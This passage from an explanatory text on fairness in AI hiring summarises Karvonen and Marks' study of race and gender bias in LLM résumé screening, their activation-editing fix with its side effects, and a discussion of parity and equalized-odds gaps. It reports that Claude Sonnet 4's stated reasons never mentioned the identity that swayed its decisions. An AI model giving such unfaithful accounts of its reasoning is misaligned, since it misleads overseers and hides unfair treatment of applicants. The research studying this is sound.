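Karvonen and Marks tried to directly reduce differences between groups. They changed the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from IT workers to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Each prompt asked whether to interview the candidate and included one of four instructions against discrimination.

The instructions seemed to work with short, simple prompts, and interview rates hardly differed between groups. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the details were Meta's, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

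Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning removed those gaps, but they returned when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every clear gap favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's page made little difference.

Claude Sonnet 4's written reasoning didn't reveal that the candidate's identity had affected its decisions. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which the model's decision changed with the candidate's identity, and none of the explanations mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the stated reason for accepting "Tamika Williams" was that her IT skills from government work were transferable. The stated reasons for rejecting "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, included his government and military background.

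Since instructions had failed, the researchers edited the models' activations. The activations at each layer are a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers fed the model artificial texts about white and Black people, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between the averages, scaled by how much each number usually varies. This gives a direction u, of length 1, that roughly tracks race. They found a direction for gender in the same way.

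The obvious next step is to set the position along u to zero, but this badly damaged the Gemma 3 models. Karvonen and Marks instead moved every activation to the midpoint b between the two groups' averages:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation and v·u is its position along the direction u. If the averages for the two groups are 3 and −1, the midpoint is 1, and the edit moves every activation to 1 along this direction without changing its other components. The researchers apply the edit for both race and gender, at every layer and every token, while the model runs. The edit requires access to the model's internals, so they could test it only on four open models.

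With the realistic prompts, the edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 percentage points in all cases and under 1 point in most. It also worked when the résumé had no name but listed membership of an alumni network, either from the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse or from Georgetown or Emory. Before the edit, the models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates. The directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways, so the models had probably been inferring race from the college.

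The table shows the side effects on a general knowledge test and on the share of candidates accepted under realistic prompts.

| Model | General knowledge | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

None of the models ended up accepting or rejecting everyone. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain all of them. If an edit brings two equally large groups to a rate somewhere between their old rates, the average can change by at most half the gap. The largest gap Karvonen and Marks highlight is 12 percentage points, which allows a change of 6, but Gemma 3 12B accepted 13.5 points more candidates, so the edit must also have made it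 more lenient. The résumés aren't labeled with correct decisions, so nobody can tell whether the model's decisions got better or worse.

### When lower sensitivity narrows a group gap

Karvonen and Marks tested every résumé with each kind of name, so the two groups' résumés were otherwise identical. In such a test, the gap between the groups equals the signed mean shift, so a model that stops responding to race also loses its racial gap. Real applicants' résumés differ in other ways, and the part of a parity gap that comes from those differences can remain even then.

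The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for the three imaginary lenders from earlier, before and after each one stops responding to the note from the branch and to the group label.

| Lender | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model C, note equally common in both groups | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Model C, note in 80% of group 1's files and 20% of group 2's | 6 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Model B, lower bar for group 2 | 0 → 13 or 20 | 33 → 0 |
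| Model A, no errors | 20 → 20 | 0 → 0 |

Reducing a model's sensitivity to irrelevant context benefits groups most clearly when that context is more common in one of them. In the earlier example, 80% of one group of teachers and half of the other were experienced. With Llama 3B, Debiasing-DPO would cut the gap between the groups' average ratings from 0.24 points to about 0.05. If experience were equally common in both groups, the gap would be zero with or without the training, though individual teachers would still get fairer ratings with it.

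Model B's parity gap grows because its response to the label had been offsetting a difference between the files. The new gap is 20 points if the bank holds everyone to group 1's standard and 13 if it uses group 2's. The same could happen in hiring. Suppose a model that ignored race would interview 40% of white applicants and 32% of Black applicants, perhaps because the white applicants had better access to internships. If the model instead favours Black applicants by 8 points, it interviews 40% of each group. Editing out race would then create an 8-point parity gap.

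The equalized odds gaps in the table all end at zero because these lenders' only errors come from the note or the label. A real model can make more mistakes about one group for other reasons, such as understanding that group's dialect less well. Consistency training and Debiasing-DPO would tend to preserve those mistakes, since they use the model's own response to the text as the target. Only the loss based on experts' scores penalizes them, and it doesn't if the experts make the same mistakes.

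Editing a model's representation of race does more than swapping a race label, because it can also stop the model from inferring race from an applicant's college. But the edit isn't designed to change how the model weighs years of experience, so a gap between groups caused by unequal experience would remain.
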